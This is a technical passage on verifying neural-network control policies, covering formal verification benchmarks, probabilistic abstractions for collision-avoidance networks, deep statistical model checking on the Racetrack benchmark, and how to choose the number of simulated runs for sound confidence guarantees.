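The results also show that the worst case can be misleading. The safeNLP benchmark accounts for 1,080 of the problems. Its networks have 128 ReLUs, as many as the Racetrack network, though in a single layer. α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved in the whole track, so it must have solved at least 871 of the safeNLP problems, each within 20 seconds.

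How hard a property is to prove depends on both the size of the network and the set of inputs the property covers. One network in a verification competition has 138 million parameters, while each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has 13,000. For image classifiers like the larger network, the usual property concerns tiny changes to a single picture, which leave many neurons fixed as active or inactive. The ACAS Xu properties cover broad ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. When researchers first tried to prove them, single proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

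Robustness can be hard to prove even for small changes to images. In tests for one new benchmark, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers, all trained to be provably robust. It timed out on 2,994 of them. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks, and the network with the highest rate was a wider version of one with a rate of 6.6%.

Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

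Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for Neural Network Analysis*, applied model checking to the network itself and also encountered state space explosion. They reduced the state space and divided up the inputs, which made their tool up to 8,000 times faster and let it handle networks with about 80 times more parameters.

### Locating all the bad inputs

A single counterexample reveals little about how often a policy fails. Enumeration methods compute the whole set of inputs on which the network picks an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues compare one exact method with three approximate ones. Coverage is the share of the unsafe set that a method finds.

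| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

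On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, leaving out about 9% of the unsafe set made PREMAP roughly 500 times faster than the exact method. RF-ProVe was over 20,000 times faster, but it relies on sampling and isn't strictly sound. Its advantage over PREMAP was much smaller on the lunar-landing task LunarLander, where RF-ProVe took 59 seconds and PREMAP took 85, with almost the same coverage.

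Finding 90% of the unsafe inputs is plenty for debugging but not enough for a safety proof, because the remaining inputs still include unsafe ones.

Even the exact set doesn't give a failure probability. As in the four-state example, the probability also depends on how often runs reach the states where the policy goes wrong, and only the probabilistic model contains this information.

### Joining the proofs to a probabilistic model

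Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called MOSAIC in 2020 that combines the two. It builds a finite abstraction of a network controller acting in an environment with random disturbances such as hardware faults or noisy sensors. In 2022 the same researchers extended the approach to policies that choose their actions at random. Gross and Spieker summarise the ingredients of the newer method, which fit together like this:

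1. Divide the continuous states into regions. Each region is a polyhedron whose faces point in directions fixed in advance, and the simplest choice is a box.
2. For each region, use mixed-integer programming on the network to find a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the policy gives each action anywhere in the region.
3. Work out which regions each action can lead to, again allowing for every starting point in the region.
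4. Collect the results in an interval MDP, in which transitions have a lower and an upper limit on their probability where an ordinary MDP has a single number.
5. Solve the interval MDP. The calculation resembles value iteration, except that each round also picks the worst probabilities within the limits. It gives as much probability as they allow to the most dangerous successors.
6. If the final bound is too loose, split some of the regions and repeat. The 2022 method uses sampling to guide this refinement.

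The two-neuron network shows how loose network bounds carry over into the final answer. Suppose it now brakes at random with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), the usual way of turning two scores into probabilities. Over the whole region from x = 0 to x = 4, the true range of y is 0.5 to 1.5, so the braking probability lies between 0.62 and 0.82. If braking leads to a crash with probability 0.05 and accelerating with probability 0.5, the crash probability is at most

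0.62 · 0.05 + 0.38 · 0.5 ≈ 0.22,

and at least 0.13. With the interval bound of −1.5 to 3.5, the braking probability could be anything from 0.18 to 0.97, and the crash probability anything from 0.06 to 0.42. The upper bound has almost doubled although neither the car nor the network has changed.

Regions cause a separate error because they allow sequences of transitions that no real run can make. Suppose a car moves half a cell forward in every step, and the regions are one cell long. A car at the back of a region is still in that region after one step, while a car at the front has left it. The abstraction doesn't record where in the region the car is, so it has to allow both outcomes at every step. It therefore allows a run where the car stays in the region forever, although every real car leaves within two steps. If each step there carries a 10% risk of crashing, the true crash probability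 in this region is at most 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, but the abstraction gives 1. Making the regions half a cell long would remove this error but double their number.

Marzari and Marchesini describe a similar problem with recurrent policies. Bounding the network's memory with a box includes combinations of values that no history of observations could produce, so a verifier may report a failure that can't happen.

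The total computation is the number of regions times the average computation per proof. Gross and Spieker judge that Bacci and Parker's methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons. Adding state variables also increases the number of regions that need proofs.

### Ten days for a collision-avoidance system

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues measured these costs on a realistic problem. (The lead author is Sydney Katz of Stanford University, not the Katz of Reluplex.) Their system advises a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

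The state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are horizontally close, and the previous advice. The advice can take nine values, and there is a separate network for each value of the previous advice. Each network has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs, or 125 in all, nearly the same number as the Racetrack network. Both aircraft accelerate at random, and the pilot moves in the opposite direction to the advice 20% of the time.

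This policy is deterministic, so the method doesn't need intervals for the action probabilities. For each box-shaped cell c, a verifier called ReluVal finds the set A(c) of all actions that the network could pick somewhere in the cell. Each action has a few random outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that outcome i could lead to. The method assumes the worst each time:

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)).

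The true failure probability from any state in the cell is therefore no higher than P(c).

Small cells are needed only where the network's decision changes, so the method starts with one cell for the whole space and splits any cell in which more than one action is possible, down to a minimum size. It first runs the network at the cell's corners, and if they give different actions, it can split the cell without calling the verifier. This took 656 seconds for the full problem, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid.

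Covering the network's decisions this well was not enough. The table shows results for a simplified version in which the other aircraft's vertical speed is fixed. The bound is the highest failure probability of any cell 40 seconds before the aircraft are horizontally close.

| Where the method splits cells | Cells | Time | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only where the network's decision changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
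| Also where successors differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Also where successors differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also where successors differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The upper bound on the collision probability in the first row is 1, which is uninformative. The cells already matched the network's decisions closely, so nearly all of the error came from spurious transitions. Splitting cells whose possible successors had very different failure probabilities lowered the bound to about 3%, with 26 times as many cells. Representing the network's actions more precisely then quadrupled the time and improved the bound only slightly.

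On the full problem, the analysis took about 10 days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. The initial division of the network's inputs took only 11 minutes of that. For a network this small, handling the state space probably took most of the time, though the 10 days also include further verifier calls for cells that the method split later.

That balance depends on very fast proofs. The run with 12 million cells took about half a millisecond per cell. A verifier that needed one second per cell would take 139 days on the same run, and the competition allows far more than a second for a single hard problem. Every cell on a decision boundary needs its own proof, but a cell cut from a larger one with a single possible action doesn't, because it has the same action.

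Each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells. A uniform grid for the simplified version would have had 236 million cells. The worst cell in the full problem spans 1/256 of the range of the other aircraft's vertical speed, and dividing the whole range that finely throughout the grid would give about 60 billion cells. Adaptive splitting avoids most of this growth in practice, but Katz and colleagues state that the worst case remains exponential in the number of inputs and that the method will not scale well to inputs such as images.

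One way around the problem with images is to describe them with fewer numbers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) places a second network in front of the controller to generate images from a few variables. The verifier treats both as one network and splits only the generator's small input space. The resulting guarantee covers the images the generator can produce, which may differ from what a real camera records.

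### A bound for every starting state

The bound of 0.0605 holds for every state in the model 40 seconds before the aircraft are horizontally close, including altitudes and speeds that nobody tried. Simulated runs from one starting state estimate the failure probability for that state only, and more runs give no guarantee about the states between those sampled. The bound also has no statistical error, but it depends on the model of the aircraft and on the verifier being free of bugs.

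The 6% figure is an upper bound, so the true probability could be much lower. Katz and colleagues compared the proven bounds with 1,000 simulated runs from each of various starting states. The dangerous regions were in the same places, and the bounds were somewhat higher than the simulated values throughout but followed them closely. Without the simulations, the researchers could not have told how much of the 6% was real risk and how much was due to the abstraction. The analysis also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated, which they thought they might otherwise have overlooked.

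Non-probabilistic methods can also cover whole regions, but they only check whether a collision is possible, so they would mark a system like this one as unsafe no matter how unlikely a collision is.

Position and velocity in Racetrack amount to only four variables, and one region could cover many cells of a very fine map. The difficulty is that the network has 15 inputs, most of which are distances calculated from the position. A verifier that treats these inputs as independent will include impossible cases, such as a car close to a wall on a stretch of road that has no wall. To exclude such cases, the proof would have to include the distance calculation, which has jumps wherever the nearest wall changes.

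One can estimate the running time of such an analysis beforehand by timing the verifier on a few typical regions and multiplying the average by the number of regions estimated from the state variables. For 100 million regions, the analysis takes 14 hours on comparable hardware at half a millisecond per region, but more than three years at one second per region.

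## Replacing enumeration with simulated runs

A checker can avoid both problems by simulating runs and counting how many satisfy the property. Statistical model checking has done this for Markov chains since the early 2000s. Simulating an MDP also requires a way to choose actions, and the existing tools often chose them at random. On Racetrack, random choices give a goal probability below 0.1 almost everywhere, which doesn't measure how well a trained policy drives.

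In *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz let a trained network choose instead. They described the method as a straightforward extension of statistical model checking and built it into modes, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset.

### The procedure

The user supplies the network's weights, a property and a model of the environment. The model is a file in JANI, a JSON-based format that Storm, the Modest Toolset and other model checkers can read. A JANI model has one or more automata with variables. Each automaton moves between locations along edges. An edge can specify the condition for using it, the probability of each outcome and how each outcome changes the variables.

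The Racetrack model has two automata. One tracks the vehicle and has nine edges, one for each acceleration. The other checks the vehicle's path cell by cell and reports the first wall or goal cell it finds. The map is a constant array, so the files for different maps differ only in that array.

For one start state, the procedure is:

```
estimate(model, network, start, property, n, limit):
    successes = 0
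    repeat n times:
        s = start
        steps = 0
        while the property is undecided and steps < limit:
            scores = network(inputs computed from s)
            a = action with the highest score
            if a is available in s:
                s = next state, drawn with the model's probabilities
            else:
                s = stalled
            steps = steps + 1
        if the property holds:
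            successes = successes + 1
    return successes / n
```

For example, a straight road three cells wide could have walls in rows 2 and 6 and columns 0 and 8, with the goal cells in column 6. If the vehicle is at rest at (2, 4), the network's 15 inputs are the position (2 and 4), the velocity (0 and 0), the wall distances (6 ahead and 2 in each of the other seven directions), the differences to the goal (4 and 0) and their sum (4).

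Suppose the output for (+1, 0) is the highest of the nine in this state and the next two. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the acceleration works if the number is below 0.8.

| Step | Position | Velocity | Random number | New velocity | New position | Path check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | 0.37 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | free |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 0.91 | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | free |
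| 3 | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | 0.12 | (2, 0) | (6, 4) | goal |

In step 2 the acceleration fails, so the vehicle keeps its speed of 1. In step 3 the path check goes through (5, 4) and reaches the goal at (6, 4). The run ends there and counts as a success for the goal property, even though the vehicle might have hit the wall in column 8 a step later.

This sequence of outcomes has probability 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128, but the simulator doesn't need to calculate this. It starts again from (2, 4) with new random numbers. If 930 of 1,000 runs reach the goal, the estimate is 0.93. The estimate's error bound ε and error probability δ determine how many runs are enough. Klauck set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05.

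### Why both difficulties disappear

The simulator stores only the map, the network, a few counters and the current state, which in Racetrack is four integers and two flags. The refined map with 150 million states has 24,750 cells and takes about 25 kB at one byte per cell, whereas the exact check needs gigabytes. Simulation also works when the number of states is infinite.

The network only has to be evaluated on one input at a time. For the Racetrack network, this takes 15 · 64 + 64 · 64 + 64 · 9 = 5,632 multiplications. Each ReLU receives a single number and is either active or inactive, so the 2¹²⁸ possible activation patterns don't have to be considered. The time per call grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A random forest or a hand-written controller could replace the network, since modes only uses the action returned for each state.

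*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) compares the requirements of such methods across 18 papers. DSMC treats the network as a black box but needs a formal, executable model of the environment. ProVe, which divides up the network's input space and measures how much of it leads to violations, needs the network's weights but no model of the environment.

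Enumeration is sometimes faster than simulation. COOL-MC queries the network once per reachable state, while DSMC queries it at every step of every run, even in states that earlier runs have visited. The Taxi policy's chain has 252 states, so 252 queries are enough for an exact answer. A thousand simulated runs of 20 steps each would take 20,000 queries and give only an estimate.

### What determines the running time

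The total computing time of a DSMC check is

total time = start states × runs per start × steps per run × (simulation step + network call).

This formula does not include the number of states in the model. The runs are independent, so using 100 processors cuts the waiting time almost a hundredfold, although the total computing time stays the same.

A data set that Klauck generated for TraceVis, a visualisation tool for DSMC results, illustrates the size of these factors. For the map Barto-small, the runs started from 5,473 states, covering every position with up to 25 velocities each. The largest file in the data set covers one start state and contains 18,270 runs averaging 44 steps, or about 804,000 steps. The Barto-small job took 17 hours on 25 virtual machines with eight processors each. If all the processors were busy, that is about 37 minutes of processor time per start state.

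Klauck measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per network call. At that speed, 804,000 calls take 13 to 54 minutes on one processor, so they may well have accounted for much of the 37 minutes, although Klauck considers the overhead negligible. As with COOL-MC, most of the time per call was probably avoidable overhead. Advancing many runs together and evaluating the network on all their states at once would reduce it.

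Model size can still affect the amount of computation indirectly, by making runs longer. A vehicle that starts from rest on a straight road and successfully accelerates at every step covers 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 cells in 7 steps. If each cell is divided into 5 × 5 smaller ones, the same road is 140 cells long and takes 17 steps. A vehicle travelling at a constant 4 cells per step needs 7 steps on the first map and 35 on the second. The finer map has 25 times as many cells, but the accelerating run is only about 2.4 times as long and the constant-speed run 5 times as long.

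Longer runs can also change the variance of the outcomes. If p is the probability of reaching the goal, the variance of a single run's result is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. With a 1% risk of crashing at each step, 93% of 7-step runs succeed but only 70% of 35-step runs do. This more than triples the variance, so methods that adapt the number of runs to the variance need more of them. The variance doesn't increase in this way if the finer map doesn't make the whole journey riskier.

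The number of start states to check depends on the question. A heat map needs a separate estimate for every cell, so the computation grows with the area of the map. Estimating the average goal probability over all the cells only requires drawing a new start cell at random for each run, which takes about as much computation as checking one start state. But the average doesn't show where the policy is weak.

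### Choices that affect the result

**Unavailable actions.** An MDP may allow only some actions in a state, but a network scores every action and so can pick an unavailable one. A taxi network, for example, might choose to pick up a passenger where nobody is waiting. Klauck adds an extra state to the model, and a run moves there when the network picks an unavailable action. The run can never leave this state, so it has stalled, which lowers the goal probability but does not count as a crash.

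The alternative is to take the highest-scoring available action. Klauck prefers to count stalling as a fault because the aim is to judge the network. But if the finished system will filter out unavailable actions, the check should too, or it will evaluate a different policy from the one in use.

In modes, the network can see the model's global variables (the default), these plus the local variables of the automaton it controls, or all variables. The setting has to match the one used in training. Some networks also need inputs that are not model variables, such as the distances to walls in Racetrack, which have to be calculated from the state. Klauck leaves networks that take camera images to future work, because the simulator would have to produce a suitable image for each state.

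The estimate remains valid when the network's input includes only part of the state, but the comparison with P_max becomes less fair. The optimal policy can use every state variable, so some of the gap may be due to information missing from the network's input.

If a vehicle drives in circles, the run may never reach a state that decides the property, so Klauck stops every run after 10,000 steps. An option in modes treats a run that reaches this limit undecided as one that can no longer reach the goal. Without this option, such a run can abort the simulation.

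With this option, modes estimates the probability of reaching the goal within 10,000 steps, which is usually almost the same as the probability of ever reaching it. If a circling vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out at each step, fewer than 1 in 20,000 will still be circling at the limit. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, about 90% will still be circling, and the estimate may be much too low. Circling also slows simulation. If 1% of runs reach the limit and the rest take 44 steps, the average rises to 144 steps.

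A JANI model can contain several automata, and the network controls only one of them. If another automaton also has a choice, modes picks one of its options uniformly at random and warns the user. The result can depend on how the modeller wrote the options. For example, if another car can turn left, which causes a crash, or right, which doesn't, the estimated crash probability is 50%, although the worst case is 100%. Adding a second harmless option lowers the estimate to 33% without making the network safer. It is better to give such choices realistic probabilities in the model, or to check the worst case separately.

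### The software

Before DSMC, modes could either resolve choices at random or stop when it encountered one. The developers added an option that gets each action from an external program. The Modest Toolset uses C#, while most software for training networks uses Python, but the two did not need to be closely integrated because evaluating a finished network is simple and, unlike training, does not need highly optimised code. The first version therefore read the weights from a file and evaluated the network with its own code. A later version uses the library behind the Python package PyTorch and can also query any other program over a network connection.

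MoGym, which the group released in 2022, combines training and checking. Its training part, *Momba Gym*, turns a JANI model and a property into a training environment with the widely used OpenAI Gym interface, so existing reinforcement learning programs can train a network on the model. One function call then passes the trained network to modes. Using the same model for both steps rules out differences between the training simulator and the model being checked. It does not help if the model itself is wrong, because the network will have been trained on that model too.

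The tool mcsta can also compute the best attainable probability from the model if the state space is small enough. On a benchmark in which a car crosses a city, a network trained with MoGym had an estimated goal probability of 86.57%, compared with an exact optimum of 86.45%. No network can exceed the optimum, but the difference is well within the estimate's error bound of one percentage point.

### A stress test on a slippery road

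Klauck used DSMC to estimate the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal from every free cell of the three Racetrack maps. With the usual 20% failure rate, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on Barto-small and Barto-big, but above 0.25 on large parts of Ring. It generally increased with distance from the goal, though on Barto-small it was also relatively high in the left turn just before the goal.

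In the stress test described earlier, Klauck raised the failure rate on Barto-big to 50%, and the network fell well short of the optimum that mcsta computed. After such a result, an engineer can retrain the network or decide that the test was too strict.

The optimal policy is designed for a 50% failure rate, but the network learned to drive at 20%, so the gap does not measure how well the network learned its original task. Even a policy that is optimal at 20% might do badly on the more slippery road. Computing that policy and checking it at 50% would show how much of the gap comes from the change in failure rate.

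In one small area near the start line, the extra noise raised the goal probability from below 25% to between 25% and 50%. The network had learned to circle or stop in this area, and the failed accelerations sometimes carried the vehicle out of it.

### The ignored half of the Ring map

On the Ring map, the vehicle can take an upper or a lower route to the goal. Klauck compared a network trained only from the start line with one trained from random places on the map. The network trained from the start line took about 17,000 episodes to reach the goal, and happened to do so by the lower route. From then on, training strongly favoured that route and never explored the upper part of the map, where the DSMC heat map showed low goal probabilities. The network trained from random places did not have this problem.

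DSMC found the weakness because it also started runs in the upper part of the map. Runs from the start line would mostly have followed the lower route and missed it, as the training episodes did. A vehicle that always starts on the start line and can always take the lower route may never need the upper one, but the weakness is serious if the lower route could be blocked.

The usual way to follow training is a learning curve, which in these experiments showed the average return over the last 500 episodes. Nobody could have predicted the stress test result from it, because every training episode used the 20% failure rate. The curve also could not show the problem on Ring, because episodes that never enter the upper part of the map give no information about that part.

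Starting from random places includes the whole map in the average, but a small weak area can still go unnoticed. If the goal probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2 in 5% of the start cells, the overall average falls by only 0.035. Because of the discounting, the return also depends on how far the vehicle has to drive. Episodes from random places are shorter on average, which is enough to make their curve end higher. The final returns of the two Ring networks are therefore a poor guide to which one drives better.

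The heat map also shows where more training would help. In a later project, which the web page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes, the researchers ran DSMC at regular intervals during training and concentrated the following episodes on areas where the network did badly. This significantly improved the network's behaviour in critical situations.

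## Choosing the number of runs

Two batches of simulated runs from the same start state will usually give slightly different estimates. The user therefore chooses an error bound ε and an error probability δ, and the check uses enough runs that the estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most δ. The confidence is 1 − δ. For the same start state, the number of runs can differ by a factor of almost 40 depending on the method used to calculate it.

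### A number fixed in advance

Each run either satisfies the property, with some unknown probability p, or fails to. Let p̂ be the share of successes in n independent runs. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) · E[e^(tn(p̂ − p))].

Because the runs are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8), because a run's result lies between 0 and 1. The right side is therefore at most e^(n(t²/8 − tε)). This bound is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

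The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so an error of ε or more in either direction has probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Masashi Okamoto proved the bound for success-or-failure results in 1959, and Wassily Hoeffding later generalised it, so both names are in use. With Klauck's settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives ln(40)/0.0002 = 18,444.4, which rounds up to 18,445 runs.

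The number of runs does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network, because the formula's derivation requires only that runs are independent and each end in success or failure. A Racetrack map with 150 million states therefore needs 18,445 runs per start state, the same as the four-state example, although each run may take longer.

| ε | δ | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 4,612 |
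| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 29,958 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 73,778 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 |

Halving ε quadruples the number of runs. Dividing δ by ten adds 11,513 runs, an increase of only 62% here, and each further division by ten adds the same number. Increasing confidence therefore takes far fewer extra runs than increasing precision.

The right ε depends on the decision the estimate has to support. If two networks have estimates of 0.93 and 0.94, each with an error of up to 0.01, the one with the lower estimate may well be the better driver. Telling them apart reliably requires an ε below 0.005, which means more than 73,778 runs per network.

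### Stopping early when most runs agree

The Okamoto bound has to hold for every p, including p = ½, where the variance is highest. Fewer runs are enough if nearly all of them succeed, but p is unknown beforehand, so an adaptive rule uses the results so far to decide when to stop.

The checker modes has such a rule, which it takes from Chen and Xu (2013), in *Sampling adaptively using the massart inequality for scalable learning*. It keeps simulating as long as

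n < (2 ln(2/δ) / ε²) · (¼ − (|p̂ − ½| − 2ε/3)²).

Without the term 2ε/3, the last bracket would be exactly p̂(1 − p̂), the estimated variance of a single run. The extra term moves the estimate slightly towards ½, as a precaution in case the true probability is less extreme than the estimate. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the rule stops at these numbers of runs:

| Estimate | Adaptive rule | Okamoto bound |
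| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 18,442 | 18,445 |
| 0.7 | 15,687 | 18,445 |
| 0.9 | 7,031 | 18,445 |
| 0.95 | 3,944 | 18,445 |
| 0.99 | 1,210 | 18,445 |
| 1 | 489 | 18,445 |

The rule is symmetric, so an estimate of 0.05 takes as many runs as an estimate of 0.95. If the first 489 runs all succeed, modes stops and returns 1. The true probability could be lower, but if it were 0.99, the chance of 489 successes in a row would be 0.99⁴⁸⁹, or about 0.7%. A single failure among those runs raises the required number to 609.

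In *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020) measured how many runs an adaptive rule saves compared with the Okamoto bound on several standard benchmarks, with ε = 0.001. The Okamoto bound always required 1.84 million runs. On a leader-election protocol with a probability of about 1, the adaptive rule needed around 5,000 runs, and the check time fell from five seconds to one. The rule needed 380,000 runs at a probability of 0.05 and 1.59 million at 0.69, and it saved no runs at 0.5.

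Adaptive rules can give biased estimates when many processors share the work. Runs that crash are often shorter than runs that reach the goal, so their results arrive first. A checker that processes results as they arrive would count too many crashes early on and could stop with too low an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal. To prevent this, modes selects which processor's result to count next before that result has arrived, and waits for it if necessary.

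### The rule behind the Racetrack results

Klauck reports ε, δ and the number of runs for each cell of the map, but not the stopping rule. The legend of the run-count heat map ranges from under 512 to at least 16,384, so the number of runs was not fixed in advance.

In the 2020 version of modes, a user who asks for a probability and gives ε and δ can choose from three methods. The Okamoto bound would have given 18,445 runs for every cell. The second method computes a confidence interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. At these settings it needs at most about 9,600 runs, so it could not have produced the counts of 16,384 or more. Only the third, the adaptive rule, fits both ends of the range. It was also the default, and the default ε and confidence were the same as Klauck's. The study therefore almost certainly used the adaptive rule.

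The start state with 18,270 runs in the TraceVis data also fits the rule. With the same ε and δ, the rule stops at that number of runs if the estimate is about 0.445 or 0.555.

Readers can also infer a cell's approximate estimate from its run count. Under this rule, a cell with more than 16,384 runs has an estimate between about 0.33 and 0.67. If a cell has fewer than 512 runs, they all had the same outcome.

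### Stated and actual confidence

A tool can report 95% confidence and still be wrong in more than 5% of checks. The usual cause is the textbook confidence interval, which treats the estimate as normally distributed:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Suppose the true probability is 0.99 and the tool makes 50 runs. All 50 succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The estimated variance is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 1. It therefore misses the true value in at least 60.5% of such checks.

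The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the exact distribution of the number of successes. It excludes a value of p only if a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have a probability below δ/2. After 50 successes in 50 runs, it excludes every p with p⁵⁰ < 0.025, leaving the range from 0.929 to 1, which contains 0.99. Its actual confidence is never below the stated level, whatever the true probability.

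This interval is widest when half the runs succeed, so the number of runs needed in the worst case can be calculated in advance. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives 9,701 runs for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, little more than half the number the Okamoto bound requires for the same guarantee. The Okamoto bound requires more because e^(−2nε²) overestimates how often large errors occur. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend never using that bound for probabilities.

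Even an exact interval loses its guarantee if the tool recomputes it after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, so the tool tends to stop during a streak of identical results. The UPPAAL documentation page *Confidence Intervals* warns that such streaks can create false confidence in an extreme probability. The effect is worst with the textbook interval. A tool that uses it with a minimum of 50 runs would stop if the first 50 all succeeded, and would return 1. If the true probability were 0.97, this would happen in 22% of checks, each with an error of 3ε.

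Budde and colleagues (2024) surveyed the default methods of the available tools. Five of eight tools use a method with proven confidence when the user specifies the number of runs, but only two of ten do when the user specifies ε, which is the more natural request.

| Tools | Default when the user gives ε | Is the confidence proven? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plasma Lab, SBIP | Okamoto bound | Yes |
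| modes (before the 2024 changes), SMC Storm | Chen's adaptive rule | No, but no failure is known |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson after every run | No |
| PRISM, FIG, HYPEG | Student's t interval after every run | No |
| Cosmos, MultiVeSta | Textbook interval after every run | No |

Users can often change these defaults. The PRISM manual lists four methods, including APMC, which applies the Okamoto bound.

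For Racetrack, modes used the adaptive rule listed in the table as Chen's. The 2020 paper on modes described this rule as sound, meaning that it keeps its stated confidence. The 2024 paper, which has two of the same authors, describes it more cautiously. *Properties of a new adaptive sampling method with applications to scalable learning* (Chen, 2015) bounds the probability of stopping too early, but the known proofs do not cover values of p near ½, and for other values they cover errors in only one direction. Budde and colleagues calculated the rule's actual confidence for ε = 0.05 and a stated confidence of 90%, and found no value of p at which it fell below 90%.

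The missing proof is probably not a serious problem for the Racetrack results. When Chen's rule stops, ε is about 2.7 standard deviations of the estimate, and 95% confidence requires only about 1.96. Near p = ½, where the proof is missing, the rule also stops at almost the same number of runs as the Okamoto bound, unless the estimate is far from the truth.

Since version 3.1.281, modes has used the Clopper–Pearson worst case by default. Repeating the Racetrack study with that default takes 9,701 runs for every cell. This is fewer than under Chen's rule when the goal probability is between about 0.15 and 0.85, and more otherwise. For a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.95, the proven guarantee takes two and a half times as many runs as Chen's rule.

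A two-step method recovers most of that saving, and its guarantee is also proven. It uses part of δ for a rough estimate and the rest for the final one. With 1% for the rough estimate, for example, 950 successes in 1,000 runs show that p is at least 0.929. The worst remaining case is then 0.929 instead of ½, and about 3,000 new runs are enough for the final estimate at the remaining 4%. The total, about 4,000, is close to what Chen's rule requires. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) extends the idea to several stages, with stopping rules tuned to guarantee the stated confidence. As ε shrinks, the number of runs approaches the minimum possible if p were known.

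### Averages instead of probabilities

Users may also want an average, such as the average number of steps until a run ends. Results can then take values other than 0 or 1, and a few extreme runs can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook interval on a model in which one run in 1,000 has a very large value, using 500 runs per check. The interval contained the true average in only about 39% of checks, which is also the probability that 500 runs include the rare case at least once.

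The problem also occurred in ordinary benchmarks. Stopping as soon as the textbook interval was narrow enough gave significantly less than the stated 95% confidence in 16 of 44 benchmarks, and confidence was as low as 72% in the worst one.

A guarantee requires a known upper limit on the result of a run. Hoeffding's version of the bound then multiplies the number of runs by the square of the range. With Klauck's limit of 10,000 steps, estimating the average length of a run to within one step would take 184 million runs. If the number of runs is fixed, a method that uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to bound the whole distribution of results gives intervals up to half as wide.

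### Testing against a threshold

An approval test may only need to establish whether the goal probability is at least 0.9. If the true value is far from that threshold, a precise estimate is wasted effort. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test checks the threshold directly and usually needs far fewer runs than a precise estimate.

The user chooses a threshold θ and a margin ε. The test then compares two hypotheses, p = θ + ε and p = θ − ε, by asking how much more likely the observed results are under one than under the other. For θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.91 and 0.89. The test starts with a score of zero and updates it after every run:

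- After a success, it adds ln(0.91/0.89) = 0.022.
- After a failure, it adds ln(0.09/0.11) = −0.201.

For an error probability of 5% in each direction, the test returns yes when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and no when it reaches −2.94. It returns yes after 133 runs if every run succeeds, and no after 15 if every run fails.

At a true goal probability of 0.95, the score rises by about 0.011 per run on average, so the test takes about 270 runs. Chen's rule needs 3,944 runs to estimate the same probability to within 0.01. The test is slowest when the true probability is close to the threshold, but even at exactly 0.9 it takes about 1,900 runs on average.

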